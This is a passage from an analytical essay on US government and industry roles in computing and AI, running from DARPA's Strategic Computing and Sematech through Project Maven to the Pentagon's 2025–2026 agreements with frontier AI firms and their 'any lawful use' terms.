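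DARPA paid for the research, chose the contractors, set the milestones and could cancel any project, but these powers could not produce machine intelligence. It cancelled the vehicle and the pilot's assistant, although the Carnegie Mellon vans continued as research vehicles. In the late 1980s the agency quietly redirected its money towards faster computers for scientific calculation, and Congress never demanded an account of what had happened to the original goal.

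### What survived

The battle management programme produced two expert systems that did useful planning and analysis for the Navy. For the system used on shore, developers set up a test room near Pacific Fleet headquarters at Pearl Harbor. The test system received the same data as the headquarters but could not affect real operations, and experienced officers told the developers what to change. The Navy also set the requirements, so the developers did not have to guess them.

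DART, software for planning how to load and move military supplies, came from the same strength in planning software. The US military used it in the 1991 Gulf War. Roland and Shiman report that its admirers claim it repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI under Strategic Computing. The claim is difficult to check because nobody knows how much slower the deployment would have been with the older methods.

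DARPA's money also helped prove that massively parallel computers, which divide a problem among many processors, could work. The best known was the Connection Machine, from a start-up called Thinking Machines. These computers suited some scientific problems very well but were extremely hard to program for most others. By 1993, Thinking Machines and Intel had about two-thirds of the commercial market, and competitors complained that DARPA had favoured the two firms. Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy in 1994. Some observers think DARPA's support had protected it for too long from the demands of ordinary customers.

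MOSIS, the programme's least glamorous part, may have done the most good. This service, which was older than the programme, combined many researchers' chip designs into shared production runs, so that a university group could afford to have its own design made and tested. Networking stayed outside the programme until the late 1980s. Bowen points out in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no funding while DARPA was spending huge sums on AI. The comparison is a little unfair to DARPA, because its earlier spending on networks had led to the Internet, on which the Web runs.

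### MCC and Sematech

American firms also formed their own research co-operative, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). William Norris, the chairman of Control Data, led its founding with most of the big computer and chip companies except IBM, according to Tech Monitor's *America’s flagship pre-competitive research co-operative returns to its roots*. Ten companies each paid $500,000 for shares, according to Texas Monthly's *Is MCC Obsolete?* The government's main contribution came in 1984, when Congress relaxed the antitrust rules that had made it risky for competitors to do research together.

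The National Academies' *The Government Role in Civilian Technology* (1992) put MCC's budget at about $55 million a year. Members received the results of the projects they helped to fund. The Los Angeles Times' *Goals, Current Status of MCC's Programs* reported that by November 1986 the chip-packaging project had delivered blueprints for new manufacturing methods and applied for several patents, while the software project, started a year later, had delivered nothing. MCC changed course after 1990, and Texas Monthly later described it as badly in need of a saviour. According to the IC² Institute's *R&D Collaboration on Trial*, more than 200 American consortia followed MCC, though this is better evidence that the idea was popular than that it worked.

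Sematech, founded in 1987 by 14 American chip companies, had the narrower job of developing better ways to manufacture chips. One early aim was to shrink the lines on a chip from 0.80 to 0.25 microns in stages. It spent about $200 million a year, and DARPA paid almost half. The companies sent about 220 of Sematech's 400 technical staff to Austin, Texas, for stays of 6 to 30 months. Sematech could not design or sell chips, and its members could spend as much as they liked on their own research.

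Each Sematech member paid 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with sales of $50 million would have paid 2 percent, and one with $5 billion only 0.3 percent. Small companies complained that they could not afford the fee or spare their best engineers. By 1991, Sematech was spending more than half its budget on grants and joint projects with equipment makers. Three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that it had strayed from its original purpose.

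### Did Sematech save research or replace it?

Irwin and Klenow provide the best measurement of any of these programmes. They asked whether Sematech raised or lowered its members' research spending. Under their "commitment" hypothesis, the consortium gets firms to fund research that also helps competitors, which each firm would rather leave to others, so spending should rise by up to 1 percent of sales. Under their "sharing" hypothesis, members stop repeating each other's work, so spending should fall.

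Irwin and Klenow used accounts from 71 American chip firms between 1970 and 1993, including six Sematech members. Members' research spending rose from 10.5 percent of sales before 1988 to 11.4 percent afterwards, while non-members' rose from 7.4 to 11.3 percent. Part of the non-members' increase may have come from new firms that did more research than the firms they replaced. Irwin and Klenow therefore compared each firm with its own past and adjusted for its age, its research spending the year before and conditions in the industry that year.

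On this comparison, membership reduced research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points of sales. Taking 1.4 points as typical, Irwin and Klenow calculated that members spent about $300 million less on research in 1991 than they would have without Sematech, which lowered total research spending across the sample by 9 percent.

In their model, firms could spend less on research and still learn as much. If 14 equal firms each pay 1 percent of sales into a pool and the government matches the money, the pool is worth 28 percent of one firm's sales. Let θ be the value to one member of a pooled dollar relative to a dollar of its own research. Each member can then cut its own research by 28θ percent of sales without losing knowledge, so its total spending, including the 1 percent fee, falls by 28θ − 1 percent of sales. A fall of 1.4 percentage points implies a θ of about 0.086, which means each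 pooled dollar would replace nearly nine cents of research at each firm, or about $1.20 across all 14.

Lower spending could also mean less effort. A company might count its fee as its contribution to long-term research and drop a project that nobody else was doing, which would save money at first but leave it knowing less later. Productivity figures varied too much to show which explanation was right. In principle, sharing would leave productivity growth unchanged, while less effort would eventually slow it.

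The evidence from profits is also inconclusive. Members' return on sales rose by 5 to 7 points relative to other firms, far more than the 1.4 points they saved on research, so something besides shared research must have helped them. In the same years, the whole industry was recovering, the dollar fell, a trade agreement limited Japanese competition, and microprocessors became more important than memory chips.

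The National Academies' *SEMATECH Revisited* describes the effect on research spending as small and only marginally significant, but the main estimates are more than two and a half times their standard errors, which is usually enough for statistical significance. However, with only six members in the sample, those standard errors may well be too small.

Sematech's defenders point to other benefits. Intel estimated that Sematech had saved it $200 million to $300 million through better production, in return for contributions of about $17 million a year. William Spencer, Sematech's chairman, and a co-author argued that better equipment eventually reached every American chipmaker, member or not. If so, comparing members with non-members misses much of the benefit, because both groups received it. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *Sematech*, accept that such spillovers may justify public support.

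The disagreement matters mostly for whether the subsidy was justified. If Sematech only saved its members money, they had good reason to pay for it themselves. If it produced knowledge that competitors could use for free, the members would have funded too little of it on their own. In 1994, Sematech announced that it would stop taking DARPA's money by fiscal 1997. That suggests the members valued it enough to keep paying, but not that they would have started it without government money.

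### Target, money and buyer

Some programmes did better than others, perhaps because the technical target was known, the firms risked their own money and the result had a buyer.

| Programme | Known technical target? | Firms' own money? | Buyer for the result? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLSI project | Yes, larger memory chips | Almost 60% | Yes, including the firms' own computer divisions | Market share rose; the project's part in this is unclear |
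| Fifth Generation | No | Little; firms lent staff | No | Working prototype, no commercial success |
| Strategic Computing | For some parts | Little | The services, for some parts | Mixed; missed its main goal |
| MCC | For some projects | Almost all | Members, if they developed the results | Uneven deliveries, later decline |
| Sematech | Yes, narrower lines on chips | About half | Yes, members' factories | Mostly satisfied members; public benefit disputed |

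The two chip programmes met all three conditions and have the best claim to success, while the Fifth Generation met none and had no commercial success. A known target probably matters most. Engineers who want to make the lines on a chip narrower can measure their progress and divide up the work, but in 1984 nobody knew enough about the problem of computer vision to break it into parts.

MCC is an exception to the pattern. Its members risked their own money and could use the results, yet they struggled to turn research into products. DART and the Navy's planning software are also exceptions, since they succeeded with hardly any private money. The Navy's officers used early versions of the software and corrected them, which may have kept the developers working towards something useful, as a firm's own investment otherwise would. The Air Force was a willing buyer for the pilot's assistant and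 strongly supported it, but that was not enough for the project to succeed. DARPA's purchases from Thinking Machines may even have hidden how few other customers the company had.

The three conditions also tend to occur together. Firms invest their own money when they know what to build and expect to sell it, so their investment may be a sign that a project is already likely to succeed rather than a cause of its success. Five cases are too few to separate these effects.

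The timing of the consortia makes their effects even harder to judge. According to a National Academies account of a later Japanese consortium, Japan's chip firms did almost no joint research in the 1980s, when they were strongest, and returned to it in the 1990s. American firms formed MCC and Sematech when they feared Japanese competition. If firms collaborate mainly when they are falling behind, some will recover afterwards whatever the consortium does, and people will tend to credit the consortium for the recovery.

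## Why did the most advanced AI come out of private firms?

In 1994, the Pentagon changed how it bought technology. It had long relied on military specifications, which set out exactly how a supplier had to make and test a part. That June, Defense Secretary William Perry told the armed services to describe what a product had to do, to use commercial standards where possible, and to ask for a waiver if they still wanted a military specification. The same year, Congress passed a law directing agencies to prefer commercial products and sparing sellers some of the paperwork on costs.

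The reform came about because weapons budgets had shrunk after the Cold War, commercial chips had been ahead of military ones since the 1970s, and a company that sold millions of processors could spread the design cost over far more units than a defence supplier could. The reform gave the armed services cheaper and newer electronics, but it also meant they would more often choose among products designed for other customers.

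### The nuclear laboratories' computers

The state remained the leading buyer of the largest computers. The United States carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992, and weapons designers then had to rely on simulations to judge whether ageing warheads would still work. The Department of Energy, which owns the weapons laboratories, paid for much faster computers to run these simulations. Intel built ASCI Red for Sandia National Laboratories, and in 1996 it became the first computer to exceed a trillion calculations per second. It used thousands of Pentium Pro processors, which Intel also sold for office computers. IBM's Roadrunner at Los Alamos passed a thousand trillion in 2008, partly with a modified version of the processor in Sony's PlayStation 3. The government paid for these machines and decided what they would calculate, but buyers of office computers and game consoles had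 paid for much of the chip design.

This lead lasted into the age of AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) identifies Summit, at Oak Ridge, as the leading AI supercomputer in both 2019 and 2020. It had 27,648 Nvidia chips and cost about $200 million. But the Department of Energy had bought it for many branches of science, not to train large commercial models.

### Games, photographs and rented servers

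A graphics chip works out the colour of every pixel on a screen, many times a second. The calculations are simple and mostly independent, so the chip can do thousands at once. Nvidia sold these chips to people who played computer games, and from 2007 it also offered software that let programmers use them for other work. As late as 2021, Nvidia earned more from games than from data centres.

Deep learning, the method behind frontier models, needs much the same arithmetic, because training its many-layered neural networks consists largely of multiplying big grids of numbers. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained such a network on two gaming cards, using 1.2 million labelled photographs that other researchers had collected from the web. In that year's ImageNet contest, their entry's five best guesses did not include the right label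 for 15.3 percent of pictures, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Google bought their small company a few months later.

Faster computers did little for DARPA's vision researchers in the 1980s because they lacked a method. After 2012 researchers had one that kept improving with more data and chips, and the consumer internet firms had plenty of both. Their users uploaded photographs, text and video every day. The firms had built large data centres for search, shopping and advertising, and they rented servers to other companies, a business known as cloud computing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 68 percent of the world cloud market in 2019.

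The computing power behind notable AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to Pilz and colleagues. Firms could pay for this growth out of sales and investment. Once models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 had commercial uses, investors paid for larger computers, which produced better models and attracted more customers. A laboratory funded by yearly budgets from Congress could not raise money this way. To stay in front, it would have had to go from $200 million of hardware in 2019 to about $7 billion in March 2025, the estimated cost of Colossus, a 200,000-chip system owned by Elon Musk's firm xAI.

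### Who owns the computing power?

Companies owned less than 40 percent of the AI supercomputer performance in Pilz and colleagues' worldwide dataset in 2019 and about 80 percent in 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 percent to about 15 percent. The rest is in systems with mixed owners or in private systems that got more than a quarter of their funding from a government.

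These percentages are based on the combined theoretical top speed of the AI chips in each system, in a number format common in AI training. The dataset includes systems that had at least 1 percent of the leading system's performance when they started up. It covers only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, and because it relies on public information, it would miss a secret machine at an intelligence agency. But companies generally disclose less than governments do, so the real shift may be larger. The figures also describe who owns the systems rather than who uses them, so servers that an agency rents from Amazon count as private.

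The performance of the leading public machines also grew quickly, by a factor of 1.9 a year, compared with 2.7 for the leading company systems. Over six years, that is about 47-fold growth for the public machines and nearly 390-fold for the private ones. El Capitan, the newest weapons computer at Lawrence Livermore, has 22 percent of the performance of Colossus and cost about $600 million, less than a tenth as much. This comparison makes the laboratory's purchase look somewhat better than it was, because public buyers often get discounts and the price of Colossus is an estimate. Still, there is little sign that the government bought badly. It bought a few research machines, while a big technology company may build dozens to train its models and serve millions of users.

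### What $725 billion counts

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest $725 billion in 2026, up 77 percent from $410 billion in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026) takes the figure from a Financial Times count made after the companies' first-quarter results. In February, Fortune (2026) had put the total at about $630 billion.

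The $725 billion is capital spending on buildings, servers and other long-lived equipment, so it excludes most salaries and electricity. Most of it is for AI data centres, according to *US Big Tech ratchets up AI spending to $725b this year* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by China Daily. That report treats the figure as an upper limit, while Silicon Canals, using later guidance from the firms, treats it as the midpoint of their planned spending. Some of the increase buys no extra computing power, since Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its budget to higher memory chip prices.

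The Pentagon's AI spending is harder to measure, because several parts of its $1.5 trillion budget request for fiscal 2027 (DefenseScoop, 2026) could be called "the AI budget". MeriTalk gives $58.5 billion for AI together with joint command and control, the systems that connect commanders with sensors and weapons. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* describes a much smaller line. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025) breaks down the Pentagon's first dedicated line for AI and autonomy, requested the year before.

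| Amount | Whose money | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $725 billion | Four firms, plans for 2026 | All capital spending, mostly AI data centres |
| $58.5 billion | Pentagon, request for fiscal 2027 | AI plus joint command and control |
| $46 billion | Part of the $58.5 billion | A "sovereign AI arsenal", over several years |
| $4.2 billion | Pentagon, request for fiscal 2027 | One line for "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure" |
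| $53.6 billion | Pentagon, request for fiscal 2027 | Autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics |
| $13.4 billion | Pentagon, request for fiscal 2026 | AI and autonomy, including $9.4 billion for aerial drones |

It is unclear how the $4.2 billion relates to the $46 billion. All of the $4.2 billion depends on a reconciliation bill, a special budget law separate from the yearly defence appropriations. The Congressional Research Service (2026) also lists AI among the priorities for which the Pentagon wanted mandatory funding, which such a bill provides.

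The firms plan to spend about 12 times the $58.5 billion request, and more than three times the $210.4 billion that the Pentagon wanted for all its research and development, according to GovCIO. But the whole defence request is twice what the firms plan to spend. The United States could have afforded one or more supercomputers like Colossus, and its weaker position came mostly from choosing to buy other things while the firms were building data centres.

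### Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon's drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up Project Maven on 26 April to automate part of this work. In the founding memo, he ordered algorithms that could detect and classify objects in drone footage, first for the war against the Islamic State (Department of Defense, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)*, 2017). The plan depended on Congress transferring $70 million (Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum, *The Pentagon's New Algorithmic-Warfare Team*, 2017).

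A cheap demonstration had helped to persuade Work. The Pentagon paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model to put a white dot on one kind of object in drone videos, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven. Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the project, wanted software for 38 classes of objects, so that one analyst could do the work of two or three. Government staff prepared much of the secret video for training. For the rest, Cukor said, "the only way to do that is with commercial partners alongside us", according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*.

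Google won a Maven contract that September through an intermediary, ECS Federal. *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* (Conger and Cameron, March 2018) revealed the deal. Google told the reporters that it supplied programming interfaces for TensorFlow, its free machine-learning software, to help recognise objects in unclassified data. It said the technology flagged images for human review and was for "non-offensive uses only", which understated the project's purpose of helping to find targets for air strikes. Executives also played down the deal as worth only $9 million, although Google expected it to grow to $250 million a year (The Intercept, 2018).

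*Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports that about 4,000 employees signed a protest letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war". Nearly a dozen resigned, and more than 700 academics signed a separate letter. On 1 June, the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would finish the contract, which ran until March 2019, but not renew it. Google did not promise to refuse other military AI work.

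Accounts differ on who took over Google's work on Project Maven. Windows Central's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018* names Microsoft and Amazon, and The Next Web's *Palantir took over Project Maven* (2019) names the data company Palantir. Poulson, in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, doubts that any firm simply took over, because public records don't show what Microsoft and Amazon continued to do. Kraus's account explains most of the disagreement. Another company maintained Google's algorithms for the Pentagon until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. Palantir had been working with Cukor since 2018 on a separate platform that displayed the detections alongside other data. That platform became the Maven Smart System, which most of the US military now uses.

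Google's withdrawal did not end Maven, for which the Department of Defense requested about $221 million in fiscal 2020. Whether the withdrawal seriously delayed the project is disputed. One Maven team member later claimed that ten civilians killed by a US drone strike in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if the protest had not held the project back. This is speculation, and the early software was poor. Special operators in Somalia found the first version useless and disconnected it, and later detections there were still wrong more than half the time.

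### The firms change their rules

Days after announcing its withdrawal from Maven, Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance. In the same document, it promised more work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The principles might not have prohibited Maven, since software that finds lorries in video can injure people only if someone acts on the results.

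OpenAI, Meta and Google all loosened their rules within 13 months.

| Firm and date | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" | No use to "harm yourself or others", with weapons development as an example |
| Meta, November 2024 | No use of its Llama models for military, warfare, nuclear or espionage purposes | The ban stays, but US agencies and contractors may use Llama for national security |
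| Google, February 2025 | No weapons or technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to ..."; no surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | No list of excluded uses; "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" |

OpenAI did not announce that it had dropped its ban on military use. The Intercept reported the change in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). The Independent's *OpenAI* quotes the old wording, and Palazzolo's *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* quotes the new. The new rule prohibited harmful acts rather than all military use, so an army could now use ChatGPT for its paperwork. OpenAI's spokesperson told Army Technology that the company was already working with DARPA on cybersecurity tools, and that it was unclear whether the old rule allowed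 this. But The Decoder noted that OpenAI would not say whether the ban on harming others covered military use in general.

Llama's terms prohibited military use, according to Mobile World Live, but Meta made an exception for American security agencies. Clegg (2024), then Meta's head of global affairs, announced the exception in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*. Anyone can download Llama's weights, so Meta had no technical way to stop an army that ignored the terms. The exception mattered mainly to contractors who wanted clear legal permission.

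Google went furthest by removing its entire list of forbidden applications. The new text refers to "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" (Jersey Evening Post, 2025). Two senior executives argued that companies and governments with democratic values should work together to build AI that "supports national security" (quoted in The Star, *Google pledge against using AI for weapons vanishes*, 2025).

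Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) notes that the change came weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. Politics may have affected the timing, but OpenAI had made a similar change a year earlier, under President Biden. Palazzolo saw the lucrative defence market as a motive for OpenAI. Companies that were spending billions on computers had good reason to want large customers, and Maven had shown that if one company refused the work, another would probably take it.

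### What the state still shapes

By early 2025, the firms were willing to sell and the Pentagon wanted to buy, though they had yet to settle the terms of the large contracts that followed. The Army had commissioned ENIAC for its own calculations, but eighty years later the military was choosing among models that firms had already designed for programmers, office workers and the general public. As a customer, the government also knew less about what was coming next. Pilz and colleagues warn that governments may struggle to follow progress in AI, and suggest that they could require companies to report the size of their computing systems.

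The state still mattered, because public money paid for much of the underlying research. When Cukor praised the state of computer vision in 2017, he credited a $36 billion investment by industry and the work of Stanford, Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and MIT. ARPA had favoured three of those four universities in its funding in the 1960s. Canadian public funds supported Hinton's work for years while neural networks were out of fashion. The Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, but the machines rely partly on research that American national laboratories did in the late 1990s under a cooperative agreement with Intel and other chipmakers.

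Subsidies influence where firms make chips. A 2022 US law provided $39 billion for domestic chip factories, and governments can also offer land, power or public computers. But these sums are small compared with the firms' own spending, and a factory subsidy gives the state little say over how the chips are used.

Export policy has probably had the greatest effect on the balance between countries. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, so Chinese firms have had to use weaker American chips or inferior domestic ones. In March 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance in Pilz and colleagues' dataset and China had about 15 percent, though American firms' earlier lead in cloud computing also explains part of this gap. Export controls let Washington largely decide who can buy the hardware abroad, but they do not give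 it similar control over what American companies train at home or when they release it.

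## What does the US military buy from frontier AI firms, and on what terms?

OpenAI signed a prototype agreement with the Pentagon in June 2025, and Anthropic, Google and xAI signed theirs in July. Each agreement allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $200 million, a ceiling that many people mistook for the price. Breaking Defense (2025) pointed out that the four agreements would cost $800 million in total only if the Pentagon used every option to order more work.

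The Pentagon initially committed far less, setting aside $1,999,998 for OpenAI's agreement, according to HigherGov's procurement record *HQ08832590012*. By the end of March 2026, amendments had extended the agreement by a year and added one dollar. HigherGov lists the same initial amount for Anthropic. The real totals may be higher, since the database could be out of date or omit classified work. In *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, Poulson complains that the database is becoming less accurate. He also found that OpenAI's largest federal payment was $3.5 million for separate work, training staff at the military's cyberwarfare command.

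The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signed the four agreements as other transaction agreements, a flexible form that lets a firm avoid most procurement rules. In its announcement, CDAO (2025) said the firms would develop "agentic AI workflows" for combat, intelligence and office work. In these workflows, a model carries out several steps of a task by itself. CDAO called its approach "commercial-first", meaning it would adapt products the firms already sold.

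An expert told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that prototype agreements are a perfect way to arrange sweetheart deals, though HigherGov lists OpenAI's award as competitive. The Bulletin counted more than $5.8 billion that the Pentagon had earmarked in one fiscal year for nine AI firms with ties to CDAO awards. The four prototype agreements would total about a seventh of that if they reached their ceilings.

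### What the firms agreed to do

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes a much closer relationship between the Pentagon and AI firms than a software sale. It is based on more than 400 pages of contracts and amendments that The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. Many of the pages are heavily redacted, and the documents show what the firms promised rather than what they delivered.

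All four firms agreed to give the Pentagon access to their best language models and to build prototypes. They also agreed to comment on its AI strategy, brief officials on how their models perform and where the technology is heading, and take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. Google was also to hold seminars on responsible AI and brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use the technology.

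In return, the firms could receive briefings on military operations and threats, plans for adopting AI, and benchmark datasets, which are sets of tasks with known answers. If the Pentagon gives a firm a thousand questions that intelligence analysts have already answered, the firm can see where its model goes wrong and try to correct it. A firm that sells only to businesses would struggle to write such questions itself.

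The firms also agreed to forecast the risks of their upcoming models, so that the Pentagon could avoid "strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest, because companies can emphasise speculative dangers that suit them, and that she would prefer independent assessments. Her objection is sound if the Pentagon relies on the forecasts alone. But outsiders can't test a model they don't know exists, so the briefings may still be useful as early warnings, even though each firm chooses what to disclose.

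Company staff gained more access to the military as the work expanded. An amended OpenAI contract, dated 27 February 2026, provides for company engineers to work inside the military and help its staff use the system. The engineers may go to combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in a region or a field such as cyberwarfare. The amendment doesn't show how many engineers went, or where. The government blacked out the whole section called "System Oversight".

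The Intercept found no such section in the Google and xAI documents. The government had not yet released those firms' contracts for classified networks, so the absence is only weak evidence that they have less oversight.

Little is publicly known about who owns the technology developed under these agreements. The Intercept's article describes the exchange of data but no clause that settles ownership of a prototype or an adapted set of weights. Ownership is negotiable under an other transaction agreement, and *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, a legal analysis in Business Law Today, calls the Pentagon's strategies for acquiring intellectual property in AI systems "conflicted". Under its classified agreement, OpenAI deploys its models only through the cloud and runs the safety software around them, so the Pentagon gets a service rather than a copy it could run itself.

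### GenAI.mil

The clearest evidence that AI firms have delivered products to the military is GenAI.mil, a portal where Pentagon staff can use commercial chatbots. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government, according to Perez's *Pentagon Launches New GenAI.mil Platform*. The Pentagon intended it for more than three million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors, and said that Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok would follow soon.

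ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on the Pentagon's enterprise generative AI portal on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). OpenAI had announced its part more than six months earlier, in February. Tucker (2026) mentions months of security testing in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. Claude was not added alongside ChatGPT and Grok because Anthropic and the Pentagon had fallen out over the terms of use.

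The Pentagon's figures for the portal mostly measure how many people use it. In the first five months, it counted more than 1.3 million users, who had written "tens of millions" of prompts. Even 90 million prompts would be about 70 per person, or roughly one every other day. The total had reached almost 1.7 million users by early July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*), and by September more than 2 million people had used the portal in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). That is a large share of a workforce of three million, so many of them probably now use it as a routine office tool.

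There is less evidence about whether the work improves. An Army captain who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force said in November that an AI agent his team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15. Another tool cut a reporting task from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. These are the developer's own examples and presumably among his best. His team built both tools directly with the people who would use them, as the Navy's software developers had done at Pearl Harbor in the 1980s.

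### Models on classified networks

The Pentagon assigns cloud systems an "Impact Level" based on how sensitive their data is. GenAI.mil runs at Level 5, the highest for unclassified information. Level 6 covers information classified up to Secret. It is the highest level in the Pentagon's published security guide, but officials commonly use "Level 7" for networks that carry more highly classified material. A model at Level 6 or 7 can work with intelligence reports and war plans that staff must not enter into GenAI.mil.

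US security agencies began using Anthropic's Claude for classified work early. The law firm Goodwin (2026) writes that the Pentagon and other security agencies used it for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations until the end of February 2026. The Pentagon then excluded Anthropic as a "supply chain risk". A federal judge ruled that decision unlawful in August.

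On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies for networks at Levels 6 and 7. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, develop frontier models. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle run large clouds, and Nvidia designs chips and publishes models. The eighth company, the start-up Reflection AI, had not yet publicly released a model. In Warren (2026), *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Pentagon why it chose Reflection AI.

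A Pentagon official told the Miami Herald that some of the companies had active contracts while others had only agreed to sign one, so the announcement did not mean that eight models were already in use on secret networks. The Pentagon did not say what it would pay. It presented the number of suppliers as protection against "vendor lock", in which a customer becomes so dependent on one product that it can't practically switch. Warren suspected another motive, since officials reportedly hoped the deals would push Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's terms, and the Pentagon could easily have had both.

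In November 2026, the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, following a presidential order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal writing. The new name does not mean the office has a more capable system. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that programmes and partnerships continue as before, and ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that the order does not require changes to contracts.

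By December, the office had a busy unclassified portal and planned to add more models to it. It also had prototype work with OpenAI that ran until June 2027, and a set of classified agreements whose results outsiders could not check. It was spending heavily on the systems around the models too. In July it gave Accenture, a consulting firm, an $821 million order, worth more than the four prototype ceilings combined, for work on the War Data Platform, which connects the department's data.

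### What "any lawful use" permits

Software suppliers usually require customers to follow their usage policies. When OpenAI announced its pilot programme in June 2025, it said all uses had to follow its policies. By early 2026, the Pentagon wanted ChatGPT for "all lawful uses". *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that OpenAI took months to decide, partly because it was unsure whether its employees would accept this. The May announcement used a similar phrase, "lawful operational use". The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals* presumes that all eight companies accepted the same terms, but the Pentagon has not published the contracts.

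Under an "any lawful use" clause, a firm can't block a legal use just because it disapproves. Pentagon lawyers normally decide first what is legal. Courts and Congress can overrule them later, but much of the work is secret, so a court may never hear about a legally doubtful use. The case for the clause is that elected governments should set military policy, and that a commander shouldn't have to check a company's rules during an operation.

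Several laws still apply. The law of war forbids attacks on civilians and attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm compared with the military gain. The Constitution's Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally requires a court order to wiretap people in the United States for intelligence purposes, and Executive Order 12333 sets rules for the intelligence agencies. The Posse Comitatus Act limits the military's role in domestic policing.

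The main Pentagon rule for weapons is Directive 3000.09, which requires realistic testing and requires that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot, and Warren notes that no law prohibits autonomous lethal weapons. The department can change the directive without asking Congress.

Suppose an analyst wants a model to list Americans who visited certain mosques, using phone location records the department bought from a data broker. A company policy against mass surveillance would rule this out. Under an "any lawful use" term, whether the analyst may do this depends on how government lawyers interpret privacy law, which is much less strict about data for sale than about wiretaps. Warren says the department regularly buys large datasets containing Americans' personal information.

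### The limits that OpenAI and Google kept

OpenAI published part of its agreement for classified networks in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company rules out three uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. But the contract also allows "all lawful purposes", so the protection depends on the detailed wording.

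The weapons clause in OpenAI's contract applies only where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". In those cases, the Pentagon may not use the system to direct autonomous weapons independently. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood at signing, so a later change would not loosen its terms. In the published text, however, the only dated reference is to Directive 3000.09, in a sentence about testing. The sentence about human control refers to department policy without giving a date. Unpublished parts of the contract may specify that the policy in force at signing applies.

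The first version of the surveillance clause banned only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Days later, on 2 March, OpenAI strengthened it by adding a ban on intentional domestic surveillance, including deliberate tracking with purchased data. This would cover the search for mosque visitors. It is less clear whether the ban would cover a search for a foreign spy that also collects thousands of Americans' records, since the department could say that it did not intend to monitor those Americans.

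OpenAI also said that the agreement excludes the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA. Poulson points out that OpenAI had an active contract with Cyber Command at the time. Cyber Command is not an intelligence agency, so the contract does not directly contradict OpenAI's statement, but one officer has traditionally led both Cyber Command and the NSA.

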